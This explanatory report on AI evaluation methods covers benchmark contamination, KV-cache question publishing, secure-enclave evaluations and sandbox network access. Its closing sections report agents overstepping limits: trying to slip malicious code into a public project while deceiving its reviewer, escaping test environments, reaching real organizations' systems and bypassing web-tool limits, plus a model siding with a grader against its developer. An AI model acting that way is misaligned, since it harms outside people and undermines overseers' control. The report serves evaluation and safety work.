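Replacing easy tasks keeps the benchmark challenging but changes what a score means. Suppose a model gets 90 percent on the sixth of the questions being replaced and 50 percent on the new ones. Its overall score drops by (90 − 50)/6, or nearly 7 points, though the model hasn't changed. To keep its leaderboard consistent, the LiveBench team planned to run up to 50 models on about 200 questions every month. Models that leave the leaderboard get no score on the new questions.

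According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release allows like-for-like comparison because it fixes the set of tasks. The best model in the original paper scored 64.7 percent, and the top scores in the saturation study by Akhtar and colleagues were around 79 percent. The questions had changed between the two, so the 14-point difference doesn't measure how much models improved.

LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems, records when each problem was published, so an evaluator can test a model using only problems that appeared after its training ended. This works only while someone keeps adding problems. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, the latest release as of July 2026 was still version 6, whose 1,055 problems date from May 2023 to April 2025. A model trained on data from 2026 could have seen all of them.

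*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the collection of tasks for coding agents. The researchers started with about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub linked to reported issues. They kept changes that developers had accepted, and that resolved a single issue, touched between 1 and 15 files and came with tests. A language model then read each project's documentation and wrote instructions for installing the software. Finally, a program checked that at least one of the new tests failed before the fix and that all the failing tests passed afterwards. This produced 21,336 tasks from 3,468 projects, of which the researchers initially used 294 as a benchmark.

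These tasks are fresh and real, but the filters favor certain kinds of work. Only 31 percent of projects had at least one task for which the installation step succeeded. A fifteen-year-old billing system with undocumented dependencies would probably be filtered out, even if it were public. All the tasks are in Python, and changes without tests are excluded.

Automation also makes quality harder to control. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a model on human judgments from SWE-bench Verified to label tasks. The model was right about whether the tests were fair 67 percent of the time. It was right about whether the issue was clear 79 percent of the time, which is no better than always choosing the more common label. SWE-rebench acknowledges that some tasks may be unsolvable or badly described, so its scores may be lower than those on a hand-checked benchmark.

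This makes a drop in score on fresh tasks hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 39.7 percent of SWE-bench Verified but only 21.3 percent of the SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. Part of that gap may come from leaked answers and part from faulty or harder tasks. Scores can differ even between two batches from the same pipeline. Badertdinov and colleagues ran 13 model configurations on tasks from January 2025 and the March–April set. GPT-4.1 fell from 31.1 to 26.7 percent, while nine configurations scored higher on the later tasks, including one that rose from 8.5 to 12.2 percent. A buyer who compared one model's January score with another's March–April score could therefore mistake a change in the tasks for a difference between the models.

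SWE-rebench is still active. *SWE-rebench leaderboard* (Andriushchenko, 2026) lists 860 curated tasks divided by month, but individual updates are much smaller. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench* report on the February 2026 results gives scores on 57 new tasks, with Claude Opus 4.6 first at 65.3 percent and DeepSeek-V3.2 sixth at 60.9 percent. Each task is worth about 1.75 percentage points, so the gap between the two models is two or three tasks.

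AI Productivity's *SWE-rebench February Results* reports that the top six models are within 1.3 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but nearly six points apart on the fresh tasks, and treats this as a clue to how some models got their older scores. It may be one, but a six-point gap on 57 tasks could easily be chance. The same update dropped a limit of 80 steps per task and relied instead on a cap on the amount of text, so differences from earlier months could reflect the new test conditions as well as the new tasks.

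The organizers have since moved to larger batches. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* article describes an update with 110 tasks from March, April and part of May 2026. For a model that solves 65 percent of the tasks, the larger batch reduces the standard error from 6.3 points to 4.5. But larger batches take longer to collect, which gives the earliest tasks in each batch more time to enter training data.

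Whether a task is fresh depends on the model, so a fair comparison between an old model and a new one has to use tasks that appeared after the newer model's training ended. SWE-rebench marks a model's results as possibly contaminated when the tasks predate the model's release.

If developers start using different libraries, a benchmark whose topics change with them will represent current work better than a fixed one. An evaluator who also wants to track progress can run a few unchanged models on every batch. The changes in their scores show roughly how much harder or easier the new tasks are, for as long as those models remain available.

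### Questions that are hard to train on

Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing questions in a form that a model can answer but can't learn from. Evaluators would then not have to keep renewing the questions, and everyone could keep using the same test. They argue for this design from related research and do not present a working benchmark.

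The idea relies on the key-value cache, which most language models use. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes numbers called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. Storing them in the cache saves the model from reprocessing the question each time it produces a word. The evaluator would run each question through a widely used "anchor model" and publish the cache, the last token's state just before the final layer, and the answer in plain text. The anchor model could begin its answer from the cache and that state alone, but ordinary training needs the question's tokens, because it teaches a model to predict each token from the ones before it.

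This would probably prevent most accidental contamination, since programs that collect web text would find no question to collect. It looks weaker against a developer who wants to cheat. Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, also needs the whole question. But if a model can produce an answer from the cache, a developer can compare that answer with the published one and adjust the model to make the right answer more likely. The paper's definition of "unlearnable" doesn't exclude this. It requires that training on the data not improve a model's general performance, but a cheating developer only needs to raise the benchmark score.

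Someone might also recover the questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct text from a cache, and report that these are much less effective on many current models because of how their attention layers share keys and values. Developers could add noise as a further defense. A simpler attack may be to load the cache and instruct the model to repeat the question, since a model with enough information to answer a question can probably also reproduce it roughly.

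Published answers can also reveal the questions. Unlike a multiple-choice answer such as "B", a solution to a coding task may show what the task was. A model could train on the solution without ever seeing the question.

Testing other models is also difficult, because a cache made by one model is meaningless to another. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest translating it with a mathematical mapping computed from the weights of both models. Outsiders don't have the weights of most commercial models, and those models' APIs generally accept text, not caches, so the developers would have to run the test themselves. The paper cites experiments that joined the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another with little loss of performance. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a translated cache preserves every detail of a hard question. A low score could mean that the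 model lacked the skill or that the translation lost part of the problem. As with secret questions, outsiders couldn't read the question to find out.

Storage seems manageable for short questions. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that all of MMLU would fit in about 3.7 gigabytes after compression. A cache for 100,000 tokens takes 50 gigabytes with the older model Llama 2 7B, but they estimate that compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes by keeping only 0.7 percent of the cache, which they say has a subtle effect on performance. Keeping 12 percent, which they cite as enough to maintain performance, would take 6 gigabytes.

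The proposal is least suited to agents. Al-Lawati and colleagues list conversations and highly dynamic agent tasks among the benchmarks that are incompatible or only partly compatible with it, because each step changes what the model sees next. A coding agent might open any of a thousand files in any order, and the keys and values for each file depend on everything the agent has read before it, so the evaluator can't compute them all in advance. If the files are in plain text, the agent's developer can record them. Otherwise, someone who holds the originals would have to encode each file as the agent opens it, and the evaluator would again be running a private test.

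## Testing a model without handing over the model or the questions

When an outside evaluator tests a commercial model, usually either the developer receives the questions or the evaluator receives the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) call the problem of protecting both sides "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. The two sides can arrange a remote evaluation in four main ways, and their choice affects who sees what and which version of the system the evaluator tests.

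### Four arrangements for remote evaluation

The developer's main secret is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy can run the model.

| Arrangement | Who sees the questions | Who sees the weights | Main chance to tamper | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator calls the developer's API | Both | Developer | Developer could log the questions, or answer with a different model | Whatever the developer serves, which can be the live product |
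| Developer hands over the weights | Evaluator | Both | Developer could supply a special version; evaluator could leak or alter the model | A fixed copy without the product around it |
| Evaluator runs a submission server | Evaluator | Both, if the submission includes them | Submitted program could try to send the questions out | Whatever the developer packages for the test |
| Both use a secure enclave | Evaluator | Developer | Either side could exploit flaws in the hardware or approved code; developer could load a special version | A fixed copy loaded for the test |

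Calling the API is the easiest arrangement and can be the most realistic. If the company choosing a coding agent plans to use the vendor's API, a test through that API covers the same service, with its current filters and updates. But the questions are only semi-private, because the vendor receives them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that contracts and no-logging rules keep outside evaluators' prompts confidential. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) warns that such safeguards can still fail by accident.

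An API also gives the evaluator no proof of which model answered. A developer that recognized the evaluator's account could send that account's requests to a more cautious version. Even when the developer is honest, its public service can be the wrong thing to test. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the service's safeguards can hide what the model is capable of, and that limits on the number of requests may leave too few results for reliable statistics.

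If a developer gives an evaluator the model's weights, the evaluator can keep the questions private, but the weights, the developer's most valuable asset, could leak. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it this way. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a closed frontier model's unencrypted weights in order to protect a benchmark. The evaluator would also have to supply the software around the model, so the results could differ from the product's even with identical weights.

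With a submission server, developers upload a program and the evaluator's machine runs it on hidden data. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, open from September to November 2026, entrants uploaded code that predicts whether an AI system answered a question correctly. The platform scored the code on recorded answers the organizers had never released. Submission servers work well for small programs whose owners will share them. The top ten teams had to publish their code to appear in the final ranking, a condition few sellers of closed models would accept.

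### How an enclave keeps two secrets

The operator of an ordinary cloud machine can read a customer's data, and can also run a different program from the one the customer requested and send back false results. A secure enclave is meant to prevent both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, which uses them to derive a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with it, so an operator who copied the memory would get only scrambled data.

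To show which program is running, the machine computes a hash of each layer of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs the hashes in an attestation report. Before sending any data, the customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. The customer also checks that the report contains a random number the customer just supplied, which rules out an old report.

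A hash is only useful if the customer knows which software it belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore call for reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the public source code gets exactly the same file and hash. The lowest layers of a chip's software are closed source, so customers have to trust the manufacturer for those. The guarantee also fails if the cloud provider and the manufacturer collude.

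An enclave protects one customer from a cloud provider, but an evaluation involves two customers who also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They can agree on a public program that compares two numbers, announces which is larger and deletes both. Each person checks that the enclave is running that program before entering a balance.

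In an AI evaluation, the developer may not want to show the code that runs its model, and the evaluator may want to hide its grading method. The proposed solution lets each side black out parts of its code. A tool called syft-restrict then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. If none of those functions can send data over a network, the evaluator can approve code it can't fully read.

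### The pilot of August 2026

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced two evaluations, run inside an enclave, of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. The nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) ran one using unreleased prompts from AILuminate, MLCommons's safety benchmark. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore. The nonprofit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the model owner and the evaluators.

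Trask and colleagues set out a procedure with seven steps:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator prepares its prompts and code. AVERI's prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special privileges. The pilot used a Google Cloud machine with Intel memory encryption and a single Nvidia H100 processor.
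3. Each side requests an attestation report.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, the two sides exchange mock versions of the model or benchmark to practice on.
5. Each side uploads its secret material and its code, with any redactions.
6. Each side reviews the other's redacted code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to whichever side the two have chosen.

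AVERI's prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. AVERI decrypted the responses and its staff graded them. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. The partners published no safety score, and the technical report doesn't give the number of prompts. The pilot is evidence that two organizations can carry out such a test, but outsiders can't judge from it how safe the model is.

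The computing overhead appears to be modest. Trask and colleagues put it below 5 percent, but that figure comes from a 2023 Nvidia article, not from the pilot. They found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. This contrast was already clear in a 2024 trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, which tested the old model GPT-2 on five rows of a public biology dataset. According to MINT Research, transferring the material and running the test took 71 seconds.

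Model size may be a bigger obstacle. The pilot's processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such processors for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues list enclaves spread across many machines as future work, so for now the method suits small models better than the most capable ones.

### Who still had to trust Google

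The technical report acknowledges that the pilot fell short of its design. Rewriting Gemini's code to use only open-source components would have taken too much work, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code and the approved list did not cover all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The source code of the enclave's operating system is public, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because doing so requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

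Google was not supposed to see the prompts, yet it owned the model, ran the cloud, supplied code that AVERI couldn't fully inspect, and operated the service that verified the enclave.

The pilot should still protect well against accidents. As long as the uninspected code has no forgotten network connection, the prompts stay out of Google's ordinary logs and can't accidentally pass from them into training data. The pilot protects less well against deliberate theft, though to steal the prompts Google would have had to plant a leak or falsify the attestation, which is riskier than quietly keeping a log. An evaluator who wanted more assurance could use another company's cloud and verification service.

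Trask and colleagues use "double-blind" to mean that neither side can see the other's secret. That is a fair description of the pilot, but "mutual privacy" would be clearer, because "double-blind" means something else in drug trials. There, neither the patients nor the researchers who assess them know who received the drug, which keeps their expectations from affecting the results. In the pilot, AVERI knew that it was grading a Google model. An evaluator could add the medical kind of blinding by mixing in responses from other models and hiding their sources from the graders.

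Money could also cause bias. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, said the organization took no compensation for the work. AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies, but MINT Research notes that it accepts free API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

### What attestation can and cannot prove

A sound attestation report proves that a genuine chip loaded particular software. If that software records a hash of the weights, the two sides can later confirm which model file produced the responses. Together with a full code review, the report is strong evidence about who could see the data.

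The attestation doesn't prove that the model file is the one customers use. A developer could load an especially cautious version, and the attestation would still be valid. Trask and colleagues describe no comparison between the weights in the enclave and those behind Google's public service. A simple check would be to send the same non-secret prompts to both and compare the responses. Large differences would need an explanation, although a system prompt or filter in the public service could cause them.

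The tested version was also old. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) is dated July 22, 2025, more than a year before the announcement. By early August 2026, Google DeepMind had documented a successor in *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. An older model is a sensible choice for trying out a method, but a buyer would want results for the current one.

An enclave also cannot show that the questions are worth asking. MLCommons warns that experts wrote the AILuminate prompts to be clear and easy to assess, and that these are "not real prompts" from users. It adds that a good result means only that the benchmark found no critical weakness, not that the model is safe. Secrecy doesn't fix poor analysis either. In the research review described in Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, only 16 percent of studies used statistical methods to compare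 models.

### The product around the model

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish the model, which is the trained network, from the system, which also includes the user interface, data sources and safety filters. The pilot's technical report describes Gemini's weights and the software that served them, but mentions no system prompt, safety filter or search tool. People who use Gemini in a finished product may therefore get different answers from the ones AVERI graded.

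The product could give unacceptable answers more or less often than the model alone. If the model alone gives unacceptable answers to 4 percent of prompts, and the product has a filter that catches three quarters of them, users would see unacceptable answers to 1 percent. But if the product can also search the web, it might find dangerous details that the model doesn't know, and the rate could rise again. Correcting the enclave's score for these effects requires measuring them.

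Some of this loss of validity is avoidable. A system prompt is text, and many filters are small models, so a developer could load both into the enclave. Live web search is harder to include because a search query may contain much of the secret question, and in Google's case the query might go to the developer's own search engine. The enclave could instead hold a stored copy of some web pages, but the model would then have fewer and older pages to search than it does when people use it.

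A fixed copy makes a test repeatable, but an update the following week could create another difference between that copy and the live product. Evaluators could test each new version, but every code change could require another review, and review is already the slow part of the process.

Confidentiality can also limit what people learn from the transcripts. In the general design, the enclave sends the evaluator only overall metrics, and a failure rate alone wouldn't show whether the model had misunderstood the prompts, refused for a strange reason or been graded incorrectly. AVERI avoided this problem by reading the responses itself. But OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses, so the company couldn't check the grading or study the exact failures it might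 want to fix.

The public learned even less. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government post, advises evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand and trust the results. AVERI could have published a score and the number of prompts without revealing any question. It could also release a few prompts with their responses when it is ready to retire those prompts.

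### Levels of access and missed dangers

An enclave hides the questions, but it doesn't by itself let an evaluator examine the model more deeply. Charnock and colleagues sort model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal computations or the ability to train it further on chosen data. White-box access gives full use of the internals. AVERI's test, as described, was black-box because it used only prompts and responses.

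Charnock and colleagues argue that deeper access reduces false negatives, meaning dangerous capabilities that an evaluation misses. One reason is that sampling can easily miss rare behavior. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who samples 100 responses will miss it about 90 percent of the time, and one who samples 1,000 will still miss it about 37 percent of the time. An evaluator with grey-box access to the probability of each token could directly calculate how likely that answer is, but only for wordings it thought to check.

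Further training can also bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal. When evaluators have only black-box access, a developer can help by switching off the model's filters or supplying a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests. These versions are less like the product, but the results can still be valid, depending on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator should remove the safeguards to find out what an attacker could do after getting past them, and leave them on to find out what ordinary users will see.

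The length of access also affects what evaluators can test. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can write new tests and repeat failed ones, but the developer may change the model in the meantime, so the version they test may not be the one released.

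Charnock and colleagues define three overall access levels, AL1 to AL3, based on how much access evaluators have to the model and how much information the developer shares. They suggest AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) for minor updates and AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information) for models with a sudden jump in ability. Even AL1 includes the system prompt and a list of the model's tools and permissions. Without the system prompt, an evaluator might mistake a refusal the model was told to give for a lack of ability. Charnock and colleagues base their case for deeper access on earlier studies of particular techniques, and they don't measure how many false negatives each level would prevent.

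Testing only the finished model could also miss signs that it covertly pursues goals of its own. MINT Research describes a proposal by Apollo Research, which studies this risk, to have outsiders test intermediate versions too. Apollo expects the signs to appear partway through training and then disappear from view. In one of its experiments, a late version of an OpenAI model took the grader's side against the developer's wishes 87 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for an earlier version. Versions from one training run can therefore differ widely, but this behavior increased over time, so the result doesn't show the disappearance Apollo expects.

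Giving evaluators deeper access to a model exposes its developer to greater security risks. Hurel and colleagues, whose project had Google's support, assess six types of access against seven such risks, including theft of the model and access that continues after the evaluation ends. Their severity ratings draw on workshops and expert consultations and are only indicative. The concern is still reasonable, because an evaluator who can see token probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's architecture.

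Enclaves might eventually reduce this conflict. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an interface that would give evaluators selected internal signals without revealing the weights, and a controlled exit to limit how much information leaves the enclave. The paper describes the underlying hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

### Bringing real data into the test

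So far the drawbacks of enclaves have mostly concerned representativeness, but enclaves could also improve it. Some of the most realistic test material, such as medical records or a company's code, is confidential, and its owners won't send it to an AI developer. Trask and colleagues point to MedPerf, an MLCommons platform that tests medical AI on data that never leaves the institution holding it.

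The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026. The partners plan to use PySyft for evaluations in which the data, model or benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a need for sensitive data in evaluations that aim to predict real deployments. The partners expect the work to inform voluntary standards, including ways to measure how much AI improves productivity, but the announcement gives no results.

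The company choosing a coding agent could use the same approach by loading its own codebase and past bugs into an enclave with the vendor's model. This would hide the code from the vendor and the weights from the company. The tasks would be secret and close to the agent's future work. But a coding agent also has to install software and look things up, and an enclave that blocks outgoing traffic would prevent it from doing either online.

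## Sealed test environments and live internet access

Evaluators must decide how much network access to give an agent. An enclave that blocks outgoing traffic leaves them no choice, but an ordinary sandbox can have anything from no connection to full access to the live internet. An agent can work in a sandbox with no network connection because the language model usually runs outside it. The harness sends the model a prompt, receives a command in reply, runs the command inside the sandbox and returns the output.

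### What a sandbox replaces

When the company's developers use their coding agent, it can read the latest documentation, download software packages, log in to the issue tracker and ask a colleague to clarify a vague bug report. Other people change the code while it works. In a typical sandbox, the evaluator has installed the packages in advance, the accounts are fake, nobody answers questions, and nobody else changes the code.

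These replacements can lower the score. An agent that can't look up how a library works has to rely on what it remembers, and a missing package can make a task impossible. But a sandbox can also make the work easier. Dummy accounts don't lock the agent out, and it never has to reconcile its fix with a change someone else just made. Because nobody is there to explain a vague request, evaluators often write a complete one, as in SWE-Bench Pro. The agent then doesn't have to find out what the user wants.

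The effect of removing web search is relatively easy to measure. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, gave six sets of medical questions to Tongyi Deep Research, an Alibaba agent that searches the web over many steps. They ran the agent with search on and off, and checked whether it had come across the answers online.

| Question set | Score, search off | Score, search on | Questions whose answer the agent found online |
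|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MMLU (medical questions) | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (149 questions) | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |

Turning search off lowered the score by 2 to 15 points. If doctors will use the agent with search, testing it without search could badly understate how well it performs on hard questions. But some of the gain from search may come from finding the exam's answers, which a doctor with a new patient can't do.

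### When the agent finds the answers

Researchers call this search-time contamination, which is a form of the acquired contamination described earlier. Han and colleagues formally described the problem in 2025 and detected it by checking whether an agent's searches led to Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and datasets. Wang and colleagues point out that this check misses answers on forums and exam-preparation sites. It can also raise false alarms, since a page about a benchmark may not contain the answers.

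Their method distinguishes links to a benchmark, pages with the question, and pages with both the question and its answer. A program checks web addresses and looks for long passages copied from the question. Another language model then judges whether the page gives away the answer. On Medbullets, where people checked the results, the method caught 83 percent of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms, so the true shares may be somewhat higher than those in the table.

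In one case, the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and abandoned its own line of reasoning to adopt it.

Even so, leaks explain little of the benefit of search on the hardest questions. On MedXpertQA, the agent found leaked answers to fewer than 1 percent of the questions, so the detected leaks explain at most 1 of the 12 points it gained from search. On MedQA, MMLU and Medbullets, the gains are small enough that leaks could explain all of them.

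MedMCQA falls in between. The agent scored 97.5 percent on questions where it found a page with the answer, and 84.4 percent where it found only a link to a benchmark. If the two groups were equally hard, leaks on 24.3 percent of the questions would have added about 3 of the 15 points. They may have added more, because an agent probably searches longer on questions it finds difficult, which gives it more chances to come across the benchmark. The agent scored only 61.7 percent where it found the question without the answer.

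Wang and colleagues report that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4 percent, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score of 24.8 percent and its score of 20.8 percent on questions where no benchmark link appeared. This is weak evidence of inflation, because the agent correctly answered 21 of the 72 questions with such links and 16 of the 77 without them, and a gap this large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. The agent found the answers to only three questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its overall score.

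The risk also depends on the agent. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, while Tongyi did so for 2.7 percent of the full set. Evaluators therefore have to check each agent's searches separately.

Coding tests may be less exposed than exam questions, which probably circulate on many more websites than the fix for any one bug. Hamin and Edelman found a low rate of looked-up answers on SWE-bench Verified, though that figure is a minimum and the true rate could be higher.

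Cutting off the web prevents leaks, but it makes a test much less representative for an agent that will have search in real use. On MedXpertQA, it would lower the score by 12 points to remove an error of about 1 point. Blocking only the pages that contain the answers would make the score a much better measure of performance in real use.

### The incidents of 2026

An agent with live internet access can also affect people outside the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks that agents try to break into. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models, and in 10 of them agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm.

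AISI had allowed internet access on purpose, because the agents needed to download tools and it wanted to measure what the models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the test was closer to an attacker's situation than to an ordinary customer's. But downloading tools doesn't require the whole internet, and a stored collection of packages might have been enough.

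The open connection also made the results harder to interpret. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used. Evaluators normally treat repeated runs as independent when they calculate a margin of error, but these runs could influence one another through the public web.

Nine of the 10 runs were among AISI's 43 runs of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other was among its 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, so 9 in 43 is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in a new test.

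AISI lists several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no legitimate solution. AISI hadn't told the agents to keep their activity away from outsiders. It also wasn't monitoring the runs themselves, so the behavior went on for about three days before general security monitoring detected it. Correcting the prompt would not have been enough, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

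Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude gained access to the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic believed the tests were offline, and Claude's prompts described a simulation without internet access. The connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular.

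Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found these incidents in six of them. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. In the September report, Anthropic also withdrew the claim that the models had simply believed the real systems were simulated.

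The rates of six runs out of 141,006 and 10 out of 122 aren't comparable, because AISI gave every agent live internet access, while many of the environments that Anthropic searched may have been properly sealed.

In two of the July incidents, Claude looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Someone who saw only the scores might have mistaken a broken test for a lack of skill. The prompts also didn't limit where Claude could look, and one fictional company had the same name as a real website.

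### How evaluators responded

On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) made offline testing the default for cyber evaluations. This default applies to outside organizations that test unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, and Anthropic follows the same rules internally. The sandbox may connect only to the model's API, and API keys must stay outside the sandbox. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its limits.

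Evaluators also have to verify the settings before every evaluation. They should also have the model itself try to escape before the evaluation starts, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. These checks seem worthwhile because Anthropic's review of its own recent tests found various configuration mistakes that models had used, though the models had not compromised systems outside the sandbox.

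AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, then announced on October 1 in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most evaluation work. It had tightened its controls on internet access, added monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs tests. AISI did not rule out live internet access, but it had already stated in its incident report that evaluators would have to justify such access rather than grant it by default.

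On October 9, Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). The August rules had covered only cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder incidents, in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around limits on its web tool and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic cut off access even though it considered the real-world impact minimal.

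These precautions are reasonable, but it is unclear how much they reduce the tests' validity. Neither Anthropic's August guidance nor AISI's incident report compares scores with and without live internet access. If future cyber tests underestimate what an attacker could do with a model, developers may release it with safeguards that are too weak.

### Options for network access

An evaluator can choose among several arrangements between a sealed machine and the open internet.

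| Option | Realism kept | Risk left | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network | Work with supplied files and installed software | Configuration mistakes, flaws in the sandbox, and low scores due to missing tools | Try to connect from inside before each evaluation |
| Saved copies of web pages | Searching and reading | Missing or outdated pages, and answers left in the copy | Search the copy for questions and answers; record requests for missing pages |
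| Simulated tools | Long tasks involving accounts, messages and other people | Unrealistic responses, which the agent may notice | Compare the responses with those of the real service |
| Approved list of sites | Current documentation and packages | Answers on approved sites, and unwanted posts or uploads | Enforce the list outside the sandbox; block posting and uploading |
| Monitored live access | Nearly everything the agent would find in use | Leaked answers, harm before the monitor reacts, and results that nobody can repeat | Stage violations to see whether the monitor stops them; review searches for leaks |

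**No network access** is the easiest option to verify. In Tongyi's results, the drop in scores without it ranged from 2 points on one task set to 15 on another, which suggests that evaluators should measure the drop on their own tasks. An agent can also learn more from a sandbox than its designers expect. AISI reported in April 2026 that an agent in one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred the identity of one of its human operators, despite initial countermeasures.

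Saved copies let an evaluator remove leaked answers before the test and show every model the same pages. For the coding agent, the evaluator could also save the software packages as they were on the day of each bug report. The agent could then install what it needs without finding a later version that contains the fix.

The main difficulty in replacing live internet access with saved pages is predicting which pages an agent will request. If the evaluator saves the pages that earlier agents visited, a new agent with different search habits will request more pages that are missing, and may score lower for that reason alone. Recording the requests for missing pages would at least reveal the problem.

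OpenAI now uses a saved copy of the web, rather than live internet access, when training its most advanced models (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*). *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) links the decision to a series of incidents. The change suggests that saved copies can work on a large scale, but it doesn't show that scores on a saved web predict performance on the live one.

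**Simulated tools** are useful when a mistake would be too dangerous or expensive in a real system. A program or another language model answers the agent's requests with made-up but plausible responses, such as a reply from a customer or a confirmation of a payment. Anthropic deliberately trained one model in environments that allow cheating, which made it too risky to connect to real services. To test it, Anthropic used a language model to simulate every tool.

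It is hard to know how well such results carry over to real services. Anthropic recreated elements of its incidents in simulations, including one task whose only solution was out of bounds. In that task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying its simulated results to the real world. The difference between the models is probably more informative than either percentage, but the ranking could change if some models are better at recognizing a simulation.

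A simulator can also be too forgiving. A language model that simulates a payment service might accept a badly formed request that the real service would reject, which would raise the agent's score. For coding tasks, the evaluator can avoid much of this problem by running the real software inside the sandbox and simulating only the people.

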